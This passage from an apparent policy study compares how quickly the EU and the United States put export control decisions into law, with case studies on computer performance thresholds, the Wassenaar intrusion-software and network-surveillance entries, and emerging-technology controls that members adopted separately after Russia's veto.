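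### Whether the decisions of 2023 to 2025 have reached the American list

The rule for the 2022 plenary is the last one with a clear date. In July 2024, the government's regulatory agenda, a public list of planned rules, included one for the 2023 plenary, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024). The publication listed it again that December. The rule was still on the agenda in September 2025, more than 21 months after the plenary, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). That agenda had no entry naming the 2024 plenary.

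The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review of selected BIS activity, mentions no Wassenaar rule between January 2025 and June 2026, or among the rules it reports for July. A final rule titled "Revisions to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations) went to the White House for review in March 2026 and could contain Wassenaar changes. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends EAR Revision Final Rule to OMB* (2026) quotes the official abstract, which gives no more detail than the title. Most likely, though, none of the decisions since November 2023 had reached the American list by the middle of 2026. The oldest would then have waited 31 months.

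The two lists would also have differed for about 20 months on the 2023 decisions, which the EU put into effect in November 2024. A decade earlier the EU was the slower of the two, adopting the 2011 decisions at the end of 2014, 30 months after the United States did in July 2012.

The 2026 update may have opened another gap, in the controls on rechargeable battery cells. The EU now controls them only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram instead of 350, as the National Law Review explained. A European firm can now export a cell with 400 watt-hours per kilogram without a dual-use licence, but an American competitor may still need one for some destinations until BIS changes its entry.

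### The other regimes

The date of a regime's meeting strongly affects how long its decisions take to enter the annual EU update. The European Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024) covers the 2023 decisions of all four regimes, and SIPRI gives the dates of that year's plenaries. If each regime took its decisions at its plenary, the delay between decision and update was different for each of the four.

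| Regime | 2023 plenary ended | Days until 8 November 2024 | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | 9 June | 518 | 17 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 14 July | 483 | 16 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 3 November | 371 | 12 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 30 November | 344 | 11 |

The Wassenaar delays are therefore close to the shortest that the European calendar allows. The Australia Group's additions took almost six months longer to be adopted. They included dipropylamine, which can be used to make chemical weapons, and neosaxitoxin, a poison.

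The United States added the same two substances on 23 December 2024, according to Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security December 23, 2024* (2024), a list of official notices. That was 45 days after the EU and over 18 months after the Australia Group's plenary. BIS published these Australia Group changes while its rule for the 2023 Wassenaar plenary was still on the agenda.

The United States has been slower to adopt missile technology decisions. On 8 December 2023, BIS published a rule covering the missile regime's 2018, 2019 and 2021 plenaries, about five years after the oldest decisions (Chaudfontaine Newsletter, 2023). An EU update that took effect eight days later included the regime's October 2022 list, a delay of 14 months.

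### Why the order keeps changing

The EU was faster than the United States in 2001, far slower around 2012, and is faster again now. Procedure explains much of the change in the EU's delay. When the Council could amend the list alone, it needed three months. Once Parliament had to vote as well, the lag grew to between 18 and 37 months, and under delegated acts it has settled at about a year. But procedure does not explain why the Commission now takes nine months to adopt an update, when the Council once completed the whole process in three. More member states and official languages may account for some of the difference, but the annual calendar probably accounts for more.

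American procedure has changed much less, yet BIS's lags have ranged from 6 months to well over 21.

The size of a package does not seem to explain the delay, even though a long list of technical changes takes time to draft. The light package of 2022 took 380 days to reach the EU list and 321 to reach the American one. ISP's *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2023*, from Sweden's export control agency, goes through the resulting EU changes entry by entry, and more than 100 of its lines record only an editorial change. The substantive changes included higher power limits for certain lasers and new entries for electric propulsion motors and supersonic engine technology. In 2024 the EU took less time, 344 days, for an update that added several new types of nuclear plant. Size may matter within BIS, which published the small priority rules before the rest, but those were also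 the rules it most wanted to publish.

Staff shortages are a more plausible explanation for the delay in 2025 and 2026. Miller & Chevalier describe high turnover at BIS and an extended government shutdown, and report that the agency processed licence applications more slowly. But the dates only partly fit this explanation. The rule for the 2023 plenary was already on the agenda in July 2024, and almost 14 months had passed since the plenary when the new administration took office in January 2025. BIS also continued to make rules after that. It relaxed its firearms controls in September 2025 and some drone controls in January 2026. In February 2026 it changed Cambodia's status in its regulations to match a State Department decision made only three months before.

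More money may not shorten the American delays. Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million for enforcement and technology protection in the 2026 budget year, and the agency began hiring, mainly agents and overseas officers. Turning an agreed Wassenaar text into American regulations takes engineers and lawyers, as well as officials who want the result published soon. BIS's priorities seem to explain the delays better than law, package size or headcount do. This is an inference from what BIS published first, since the agency has not given its reasons.

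### What the dates leave out

A government can start acting on a decision before its list changes. GAO learned that Australia, France and Japan informally discouraged exporters from applying for licences that the governments expected to refuse. Officials could do the same for an item that a plenary has just added, without any record in the official journal. If a plenary has removed an item, a licensing office could approve applications quickly while the old national entry is still in force. Either practice would make the real delay shorter than the lags in the tables. Nobody has published figures on how common these practices are.

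Enforcement can also start late or never. When Belarus joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group around 2000, it had export controls in its law but was not adequately enforcing them, according to the State Department. American officials had similar complaints about Russia. In the EU, a new entry takes effect on the same day in every member state, but 27 national administrations issue the licences and investigate violations, and some may need longer to train their staff.

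A rule that is formally in force may have no practical effect. In January 2025 BIS published worldwide controls on advanced AI chips, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, and exporters had until 15 May to comply fully. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. By mid-2026 it had not removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations.

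## Computer performance limits: a threshold that chased the market

A limit on computer speed goes out of date while governments are adopting it, unlike a list entry for a poison, which stays accurate however long they take. Evans estimates that in the 1990s a change to Wassenaar's computer entry took around two years to get from proposal to national law, and that a computer's performance was likely to double in that time. Negotiators had to guess how fast performance would increase.

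This control is the closest precedent for an AI threshold based on computing power. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for the US Congress, describes the military reasons for it. Fast computers help a state that has already tested nuclear weapons to design new ones with fewer tests, which also makes the work easier to hide. Armies use them to combine information from many sources during a battle.

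### Theoretical operations per second

Wassenaar's predecessor, CoCom, kept changing its definition of a controlled computer in the 1980s because new designs fell outside the old one. It settled on composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to Evans, officials invented this measure for export control and no company used it for anything else. Manufacturers had to take extra measurements to find out whether their computers needed a licence.

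An exporter using the method in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) starts with R, the number of operations a processor can perform per second, in millions. The exporter multiplies R by a factor L, which depends on the length of the numbers that the processor handles:

L = 1/3 + (length in bits) / 96

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. The exporter then adds up the processors' performance, counting the fastest in full and each of the others at 75% if they all share the same memory.

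A server has four identical 64-bit processors that each perform 1,000 million operations per second. Each processor is rated at 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 MTOPS, so the server's CTP is 1,000 + (3 × 0.75 × 1,000) = 3,250 MTOPS. With 32-bit processors of the same speed, it would be about 2,170 MTOPS. Processors that do not share memory generally count for less if the link between them is slow or the machine has more than 32. From the 257th processor on, each counts for at most 30% of its rating.

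### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the limit to 1,500. From 1996 exporters needed no licence to sell to close allies and could expect to be refused one for countries such as Iran and North Korea. The limit mattered most for a group called Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the limits for civilian buyers in those countries.

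| Announced | Fully in effect | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | February 2000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | August 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | February 2001 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | March 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | March 2002 | 190,000 |

After four years without a change, the limit rose five times in 25 months. On 1 February 2000 the government put one rise into effect and announced the next.

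The limits had fallen behind the market. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an estimate that this was about a quarter of the power of a mass-produced Pentium chip from around 2000. The Pentium would therefore have had about 3,800 MTOPS, almost twice the limit of 2,000 that applied to military buyers in Tier 3 until February 2000.

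But catching up with the market explains only part of the increase. If performance doubled every two years, it grew about eightfold between early 1996 and early 2002, while the limit grew 27-fold. The government also chose to control a smaller share of the machines on the market.

### Congress makes the President wait

Part of the delay came from the 1997 law on computer limits. It required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above a certain performance level to a Tier 3 country, and gave four departments ten days to object. If any objected, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the level, but first had to report to Congress on whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, their military uses and how those uses would affect US security. The new level took effect 180 days after the report. With performance doubling every two years,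 computers would become about 19% faster during the wait.

In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait before a higher limit could take effect to 60 days. The change came too late for the rise announced in August, which was not fully in effect until 28 February 2001, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report. President Clinton sent Congress the report on the next rise on 19 January 2001. The department's page *High Performance Computer Export* gives 20 March as the date the new level took effect, which was only 20 days after the August changes were fully in force.

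### A limit ahead of the market

When officials raised the limit in 2002, they tried to anticipate the market. A group of computer companies had asked for a higher limit in August 2001. That December, the President's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. Such a server came close to the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS. Under the CTP formula, 32 equal processors sharing memory count as 24.25 processors, so each would need about 7,800 MTOPS for the server to reach the limit. By 2004, new desktop computers had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

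For GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report and found that only Unisys was producing a server with 32 Itaniums as of May 2002. Other companies planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one. The government had taken the prediction from industry. Commerce could have done its own study of foreign availability, but senior officials told the auditors they lacked the resources. There was also little sign of lost sales, since Commerce approved 15 of the 16 licence applications it received in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS.

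GAO also found that the President's report had not properly covered military uses or the effect on national security, although the law required both. According to Defense Department figures, computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the department's military computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department study had concluded that 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials said they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, rather than on military applications.

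Commerce rejected the criticism and said it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The auditors had the stronger case on the evidence, since nine of the ten manufacturers did not sell the product the decision depended on. But a more careful report might not have produced a more useful limit. To limit Chinese weapons designers to computers below 10,000 MTOPS, the government would have had to control some ordinary desktop computers by 2004.

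The rise also put the United States well ahead of Wassenaar, whose limit was still 28,000 MTOPS. It applied through a licence exception, a standing permission that let exporters ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries without an individual licence. The American control list also had the 28,000 MTOPS figure, so comparing the two lists alone would not have revealed the difference.

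GAO reported that several other Wassenaar members accused the United States of acting alone and were unhappy that it had resisted their attempts to remove or revise the MTOPS measure. State Department officials worried that some countries might respond by dropping items from their own lists. In September 2002, eight months after the American announcement, Wassenaar also agreed to raise its limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

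A similar dispute had arisen in 1993, when the United States raised the limit in a supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500.

### A simpler formula

By then, officials had known for years that the measure was poor. A study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments had found as much in 1995, and GAO had recommended in 2000 that new measures be developed. CTP counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips performed very quickly for multimedia, so it could overstate those chips' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once and which BIS considered more important for national security.

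Frequent changes to the limit also caused mistakes. When BIS replaced the formula in 2006, it found that a provision on licence processing times still used a level of 500 MTOPS from the early 1990s. Officials had repeatedly overlooked the provision when they raised the main limit.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 bits. It is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion such calculations per second. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for all others, then adds up the results.

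The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates the figure for several machines. One is a server with four ordinary processors, each running at 2.6 billion cycles per second and producing two results per cycle. Each processor has a peak speed of 0.0052 teraflops. Weighting this by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT per processor, or 0.00624 WT for the server. A single vector processor in a Cray X1E reaches 0.018 teraflops, which is weighted by 0.9 to give about 0.016 WT. An exporter can usually do this calculation with figures from a public data sheet.

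The United States and Japan proposed the new measure in 2005. The United States proposed a limit of 0.75 WT in April, the plenary agreed to it in December, and BIS put it into effect on 24 April 2006. The lag was about a year, half of Evans's estimate, even though the President had to report to Congress and wait 60 days. That figure excludes the more than nine years between the 1995 study and the proposal.

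Negotiators set a separate, lower limit of 0.04 WT for the software and technology used to develop and produce computers. They based this limit on the chips that manufacturers expected to be making by the end of 2007. By May 2015 it was 1.0 WT, 25 times as high.

### The later limits

The main limit of 0.75 WT was 120 times the rating of the four-processor server in the BIS guide, so it could stay unchanged for about five years. It then rose to 1.5, 3, 8, 12.5, 16 and 29 WT, and has been 70 WT in the United States since March 2023.

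Wassenaar members agreed to the first of these rises in December 2009. In September 2010 BIS adopted many of that plenary's other decisions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010), but it held back the computer limit because the President had not yet reported to Congress. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, a repost of BIS's summary, dates that report to 7 February 2011. Because of the 60-day wait, the new limit could not apply before 8 April, about 16 months after the plenary. If a member proposed the rise in March 2009, as the usual calendar suggests, the total lag from proposal was at least 25 months.

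By this time the 60-day wait was the smaller part of the delay, because the President had taken 14 months after the plenary to send Congress the report. The report on the rise agreed in December 2013 went to Congress on 1 July 2014 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014), about seven months after that plenary. The 60-day wait probably also explains why the computer changes in the 2023 rule took effect 18 days after most of the others.

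A comparison of AMD chips suggests that Evans's doubling time was about right. The 2006 server had two Opteron chips with two processors on each, so one chip had 0.00312 WT. The fastest server chip in AMD's list of export ratings (AMD, 2026) has 5.391 WT, about 1,700 times as much, so performance doubled roughly every 22 months. A single chip now has seven times the performance that required a licence for an entire computer in 2006.

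The limit has risen only 93-fold since 2006. In that year it equaled the combined performance of about 240 of the Opteron chips, and it now equals that of about 13 of AMD's fastest chips. The government raised the limit faster than performance grew in the years up to 2002, but since 2006 it has raised the limit more slowly than performance has grown.

### Clusters

Buyers could also build a powerful computer from parts that were all below the limit, a problem that faster updates would not have solved. In a cluster, a network and software let many ordinary computers work on the same task. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were already combining less powerful American machines in this way. The chips also became easier to buy in January 2003, when the United States adopted a Wassenaar change that freed general-purpose microprocessors from most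 controls but still required licences for military users in countries such as China and Russia.

Under the APP rules, a cluster's rating depends on its network. If the computers use a standard network such as Ethernet, the exporter counts only the fastest computer. A cluster of 256 of the four-processor servers therefore has the same rating as one server, 0.00624 WT, which is less than 1% of the 2006 limit. The Cray XT3 used similar AMD processors running at the same speed, but Cray connected them with its own network, so the exporter had to count them all. An XT3 with 1,024 processors, the same number as in the cluster, had a rating of 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit.

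BIS probably could not have counted every cluster, because a company that sells 256 ordinary servers may not know how the buyer will connect them, and the buyer can order them from several companies.

American officials disagreed about how much clustering mattered. The State Department told GAO in 2002 that clustering had made it impossible to control fast computers effectively. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single high-performance computer. GAO pointed out that a home-made cluster could be harder to run than to build, because operators without the manufacturer's software had to do many tasks by hand.

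By 2006 there was more evidence for State's view. Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts had reached the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and BIS took their performance into account when it set the limit at 0.75 WT. But BIS still considered special machines more valuable than these clusters for national security work.

One alternative was to control the fast network equipment that clusters need. McLoughlin and Fergusson report the objection that this equipment was fairly cheap and easy to get from other countries. Wassenaar kept what Evans calls a "shell text" to control single purchases of large sets of hardware. It gave more attention to the software for connecting computers and using their combined power.

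The hardware control later became narrower still. Since a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), exporters have had to add up the performance of processors only if they share memory. Each processor in the Cray XT3 had its own memory, so under the new rule even a version with 4,096 processors would apparently have been rated as a single processor. Today's limit of 70 WT therefore covers a much smaller class of machines than the higher number alone would suggest. The later controls on AI chips use Total Processing Performance, which applies to the chip itself, regardless of how a buyer connects it to others.

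## Surveillance software: one decision, eight years apart

On 4 December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control two kinds of surveillance technology. The controls took effect in the EU on 31 December 2014, 392 days (13 months) later. They took effect in the United States on 7 March 2022, after 3,015 days (99 months), about twelve times BIS's usual lag. In the meantime the US government asked the public about the agreed text, learned that it was faulty and persuaded the other members to change it. The case suggests that faster implementation is not always better.

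### What the two entries covered

The first entry concerned "intrusion software", which lets somebody get into a phone or computer unnoticed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reproduces the definition, which sets two conditions that a program must meet. First, the program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat protective measures, such as a sandbox that confines a program to a closed-off part of the device. Second, it must extract or alter data, or change how another program runs so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

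Wassenaar listed the equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology (in export law, the technical know-how) for developing it. It did not list intrusion software itself, so an exporter would need a licence for the console a police force uses to direct its spyware, but not for the spyware on a suspect's phone.

The second entry covered systems that monitor internet traffic on the scale of a national network. A product needed a licence only if it could analyse the content of traffic, extract and index selected parts, search them by personal identifiers such as an email address, and map the contacts of a person or group. Few products do all of this, and Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, considered the entry relatively narrow. The lawyer Burns (2013) warned that members would probably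 define the term "carrier class IP network" differently.

The United Kingdom proposed the first entry and France the second, according to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. France acted after revelations in 2011 about a French company, Privacy International (2017) wrote in a letter to the Danish government. That year, journalists and campaigners reported that European firms had supplied surveillance systems to Bahrain, Libya and Syria. Human rights were the main political motive, but it is unclear whether Wassenaar's mandate allows members to list items on those grounds, so they cited the threat to international and regional security to justify the controls.

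### Why security researchers objected

People who defend computers use many of the same methods as people who attack them. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points. A researcher who discovers a flaw in a program often has to write an exploit, software that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that the flaw is real. If the exploit escapes a sandbox and runs instructions supplied from outside the program, it meets both parts of the definition, whatever the researcher's purpose.

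Under the rule that BIS proposed in 2015, a researcher in Texas who found such a flaw in a router made in Japan could have needed a licence to email the manufacturer an unpublished explanation of how to exploit it. The explanation is arguably technology for developing intrusion software, and the email is an export. The researcher could have posted the explanation online without a licence, even though criminals could read it there, because American export rules do not cover published information.

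Some of the fears went too far. Ruohonen and Kimppa point out that firewalls and antivirus programs also extract data, but they do not normally hide from monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, so they do not meet the first part of the definition. Their better point is that the definition missed the many attacks that exploit a simple error in a program's logic and do not need to run outside instructions.

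*Export Controls, Human Security and Cyber-surveillance Technology* (Bromley 2017), a study for SIPRI, reports that other experts thought the controls would do little harm to defensive work if governments applied them properly. That may be right, but researchers would have had to trust dozens of licensing offices to interpret broad wording narrowly.

### The European path

The EU added both entries to its control list in its first update by delegated act, which the European Commission adopted on 22 October 2014. In April, Parliament, the Council and the Commission had noted the Wassenaar agreement on these controls in a joint statement attached to the regulation that created the new procedure. But the Commission did not mention surveillance or security research in the preamble to the October act. The procedure did not require the Commission to consult the public, and the Commission could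 not have rewritten the entries on its own.

Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member but has several leading surveillance companies, was probably faster still. According to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Israel's export control law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated". The faulty wording would therefore have applied there as soon as the list changed.

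### The American path

BIS adopted most of the plenary's other decisions in August 2014 but held these two entries back. Several rights groups had already urged the government to act. In May 2014, *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes*, which Anderson (2014) wrote with Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and others, called the uncontrolled export of surveillance technology a growing threat to human rights.

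The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule on 20 May 2015, more than 17 months after the agreement. It asked for comments because it did not know what effect the rule would have. The next day, its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendment* (2015) put the decisions of the following plenary into force without a prior proposal. The delay was therefore specific to the surveillance entries.

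The proposal confirmed much of what researchers had feared. BIS wrote that the entries covered penetration testing products and the controlled technology included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. BIS could have asked them for source code, and it would normally have refused a licence for anything that could use zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. It expected to soften the effect with broad licences to certain kinds of buyers.

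The public had until 20 July to respond, and BIS received almost 300 comments, which it summarised in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal. Many commenters said that the entries were too broad and described the intended targets inaccurately, that licensing would heavily burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple security research. The government decided that amending its own rule would not be enough and went back to Wassenaar.

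Bromley's *Human rights, the European Union and dual-use export controls* recounts that other members resisted in 2016 and Wassenaar made only minor adjustments. The United States had wanted to remove the concept of intrusion software altogether, but never achieved this. In December 2017, however, the members agreed to three substantial changes. They replaced "operation" and "communication with" by the narrower "command and control". They also excluded technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and software that only provides basic updates. Ruohonen and Kimppa date the renegotiation to the December 2016 plenary, but BIS and Bromley place the main changes a year later.

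BIS then took almost four years to publish a rule. The Federal Register published the interim version, *Information Security Controls* (2021), on 21 October 2021, and it was due to take effect on 19 January 2022. After companies asked for more time to prepare, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2022) moved the date to 7 March. Exporters had 137 days' notice, whereas BIS usually gives none for a Wassenaar rule.

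The new rule was much less restrictive than the 2015 proposal. A licence exception lets companies ship the listed items to most destinations without applying for a licence. They still need one for government buyers in many countries and for many private buyers in countries such as China and Russia. They also cannot use the exception if they have reason to know that someone will use the product to break into a system without its owner's permission. BIS expected only 170 more licence applications a year.

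Even then, BIS made drafting mistakes. In May 2022 it had to restore a paragraph it had deleted by accident and narrow a part of the exception it had made too wide. Some researchers still found the new exclusions too narrow, because they often share information about exploits without trying to fix a particular flaw. BIS replied that much of this work was outside the controls anyway and promised guidance instead of new wording.

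### Europe under the original wording

The corrected text took effect in the EU on 15 December 2018, 373 days after Wassenaar published it. By then, European exporters had worked under the original wording, with minor changes in 2016, for almost four years. If that wording was as harmful as American researchers feared, some of the damage should have appeared in Europe.

The best figures come from journalists who asked national authorities for their licensing records. The Correspondent's *How European spy technology falls into the wrong hands* reported that EU states had approved exports of surveillance technology at least 317 times. According to Bromley, the states had refused 14 applications since the start of 2014, so they approved about 96% of those they decided. Around 30% of the approved licences were for countries that the research group Freedom House classed as "not free". The figures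 cover only 17 member states because the other 11 did not provide data. They also include phone-interception devices, which Wassenaar had listed a year earlier, and start before the new entries took effect.

Governments applied the same control wording differently. Germany required an individual licence for exports of intrusion software, while Italy issued global licences that covered several shipments to multiple destinations over several years. Italy revoked the export licence of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, in April 2016. Help Net Security's *The failure of EU's regulation on cyber-surveillance tech exports* attributes that decision mostly to a diplomatic dispute with Egypt over the murder of an Italian student. Denmark licensed network-surveillance systems for China and the United Arab Emirates. Gamma Group, which made the FinFisher spyware, reportedly moved its FinFisher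 work to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

These accounts suggest that the European controls restrained the surveillance trade too little. There is much less evidence that they obstructed defensive work. Bromley describes researchers' worries at length but, in discussing how EU states applied the entries, mentions no researcher or penetration-testing company that was refused a licence. This is weak reassurance, because licensing records would not show whether researchers kept discoveries private for fear of breaking the law, or how many ignored the rule or never heard of it.

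### A failure to implement, or a useful review?

One interpretation of the American delay is that the United States simply failed to keep the promise it made when it joined the consensus in 2013. The other is that American review repaired a badly drafted text that faster governments had already made law. Dividing the delay into stages shows how much of it each interpretation can explain.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of the delay |
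|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to proposed rule | 4 December 2013 – 20 May 2015 | 532 | 18% |
| Public comment and renegotiation | 20 May 2015 – 7 December 2017 | 932 | 31% |
| Revised text to rule in effect | 7 December 2017 – 7 March 2022 | 1,551 | 51% |

Only the middle stage was clearly spent finding and correcting the fault. In the first stage, American agencies discussed how to combine the new entries with existing encryption controls, and some of that work was probably necessary. The last stage is much harder to defend, because BIS adopted other decisions of the December 2017 plenary on 24 October 2018. If it had included the corrected surveillance entries then, they would have taken effect more than three years earlier, and the United States would still have benefited fully from renegotiating them.

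The network-surveillance entry is also hard to reconcile with the second reading. It attracted far fewer comments in 2015, and none of the three main changes of 2017 concerned it. BIS has often split a plenary's decisions between two rules, so it could have adopted this entry years before the other, but neither took effect until 2022.

Not every improvement depended on Wassenaar. The licence exception that makes the American rule so mild is national policy, and BIS could have offered something like it in 2015. The renegotiated entry, however, no longer covers explaining a vulnerability to a government agency, so researchers can now do this even in countries where the exception does not apply. The change also applies to exporters in every other member state that adopted the new text.

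The delay may have been less dangerous than its length suggests. BIS noted in 2015 that it already controlled many of these products because they contained encryption, although most encryption products qualified for a licence exception. Europe's record also makes it doubtful that quick American adoption would have stopped many sales to repressive governments. The effect would have depended largely on how strictly BIS used its power to refuse licences.

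Two months of public comment exposed the fault, and the United States could have asked its experts in early 2014, or before the vote. Keeping the controls out of American law while the talks continued did protect American researchers from the original wording. It may also have strengthened the government's position in Vienna, since other members presumably wanted a major producer to take part.

This case shows that dozens of governments can agree on a faulty text and that a national review can catch the fault, but not how often either happens. The surveillance entries were unusual because they affected a large community of outside experts who understood the wording, used similar tools every day and were willing to write to the government. A new entry for a machine tool or a toxin would affect far fewer people. The dispute also became well known because the review found a serious problem.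 Reviews that find nothing get little attention, so counting only famous cases would exaggerate the value of delay.

Wassenaar's rules require members to keep their proposals confidential, so consulting the public before a plenary would be difficult. A government could still ask researchers how they would read a draft definition without revealing which state proposed it or how the others responded.

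## One set of blocked controls, adopted state by state

All members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had approved the surveillance entries, but one then held them back. After 2022, by contrast, many members wanted new controls on quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking machines, but the plenary did not adopt them, reportedly because Russia objected. Governments put the controls into their own law at different times. Japan and Spain started in May 2023, and the EU as a whole followed on 15 November 2025, almost 30 months later.

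Implementation lag can't be measured for these controls because there was no plenary decision to count from. But they show how far members' lists can diverge when states that broadly agree have to act separately.

### What Russia blocked

Russia belongs to Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it can veto new entries in all three. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cited testimony to a US Senate committee for reports that Russia had blocked important Wassenaar controls on emerging technologies. The memorandum to the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) blamed Russia directly. SIPRI wrote in 2026 that several major proposals had failed in Wassenaar since 2022 and that Russia had been using its veto.

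None of these accounts describes the vote on a particular item. SIPRI also notes that negotiations on new entries are often long even without a Russian veto, so some of the proposals might have failed or changed anyway.

According to SIPRI, the Wassenaar talks still gave members a forum to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which states later adopted on their own. The numbering of the resulting lists suggests that officials worked from common drafts. Quantum computers are entry 4A906 on the American list and 4A506 on the EU's. Cryogenic wafer probers, which test chips at very low temperatures, are 3B904 and 3B504. About a dozen entries pair up this way. The United States already used the 500s for firearms and spacecraft, so it put the new controls in the 900s.

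### An American record of who had followed

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted its version on 6 September 2024 in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). The rule requires a licence to send the listed quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing items to any country, but a new licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), lets exporters ship an item without one if the destination's government has an equivalent control on it. For other destinations, BIS normally approves applications for close allies and refuses them for countries such as China and Russia. It decides the rest case by case.

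The exception rewards governments that copy the American controls by giving their companies easier access to American technology. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it anticipated that more countries would soon adopt similar controls. To make the exception work, BIS has to publish which partners have equivalent controls for which items. It does this in a table, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), which is therefore an official record of where national controls diverge.

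The first version of the table listed eight partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) version of 2 December 2024 listed 14 and had 26 rows, with separate rows for equipment, materials, software and technology. The last column below gives the number of rows in which each partner appears, including rows where BIS recognised only part of an entry.

| Jurisdiction | First controls | Date | Rows matched by December 2024 (of 26) |
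|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Chipmaking items | 23 May 2023 | 14 |
| Spain | Quantum computing, additive manufacturing and other emerging technologies | 31 May 2023 | 9 |
| Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment | 23 June 2023 | 26 |
| United Kingdom | Quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing items | By 6 September 2024 | 26 |
| Italy | Quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing items | By 6 September 2024 | 26 |
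| Germany | Quantum and semiconductor items | By 6 September 2024 | 16 |
| Australia | Quantum and semiconductor items | By 6 September 2024 | 13 |
| Canada | Quantum and semiconductor items | By 6 September 2024 | 13 |
| France | Quantum and semiconductor items | By 6 September 2024 | 12 |
| United States | Quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing items | 6 September 2024 | – |
| EU as a whole | Most of the same items, plus AI chips and others | 15 November 2025 | – |

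The dates are of different kinds. For Japan, Spain and the Netherlands, the White Paper gives the day each government adopted its rule, which may have taken effect later. For the next six countries, 6 September 2024 is the latest possible implementation date, because BIS recognised only controls that a partner had already implemented. Some of these countries probably acted months earlier.

The American rule covers only new items. The United States had already introduced controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, so it was the first of these governments to act on advanced chips, even though it comes late in this table.

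The countries also differed in what they controlled. By December 2024 all 14 partners had a control on quantum computers that BIS considered equivalent, and 13 had one on the technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, an advanced design. Only six had one on the cooling systems that keep quantum hardware near absolute zero. Five had one on additive manufacturing equipment: Italy, the United Kingdom, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands.

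Spain's 2023 list covered additive manufacturing, but Spain was not among the five, probably because it controlled different machines. According to Global Sanctions, Spain's list in 2026 covered additive manufacturing equipment for energetic materials, which include explosives and propellants. An exporter who knew only that Spain controlled "additive manufacturing" could easily be wrong about whether the list covered a particular printer.

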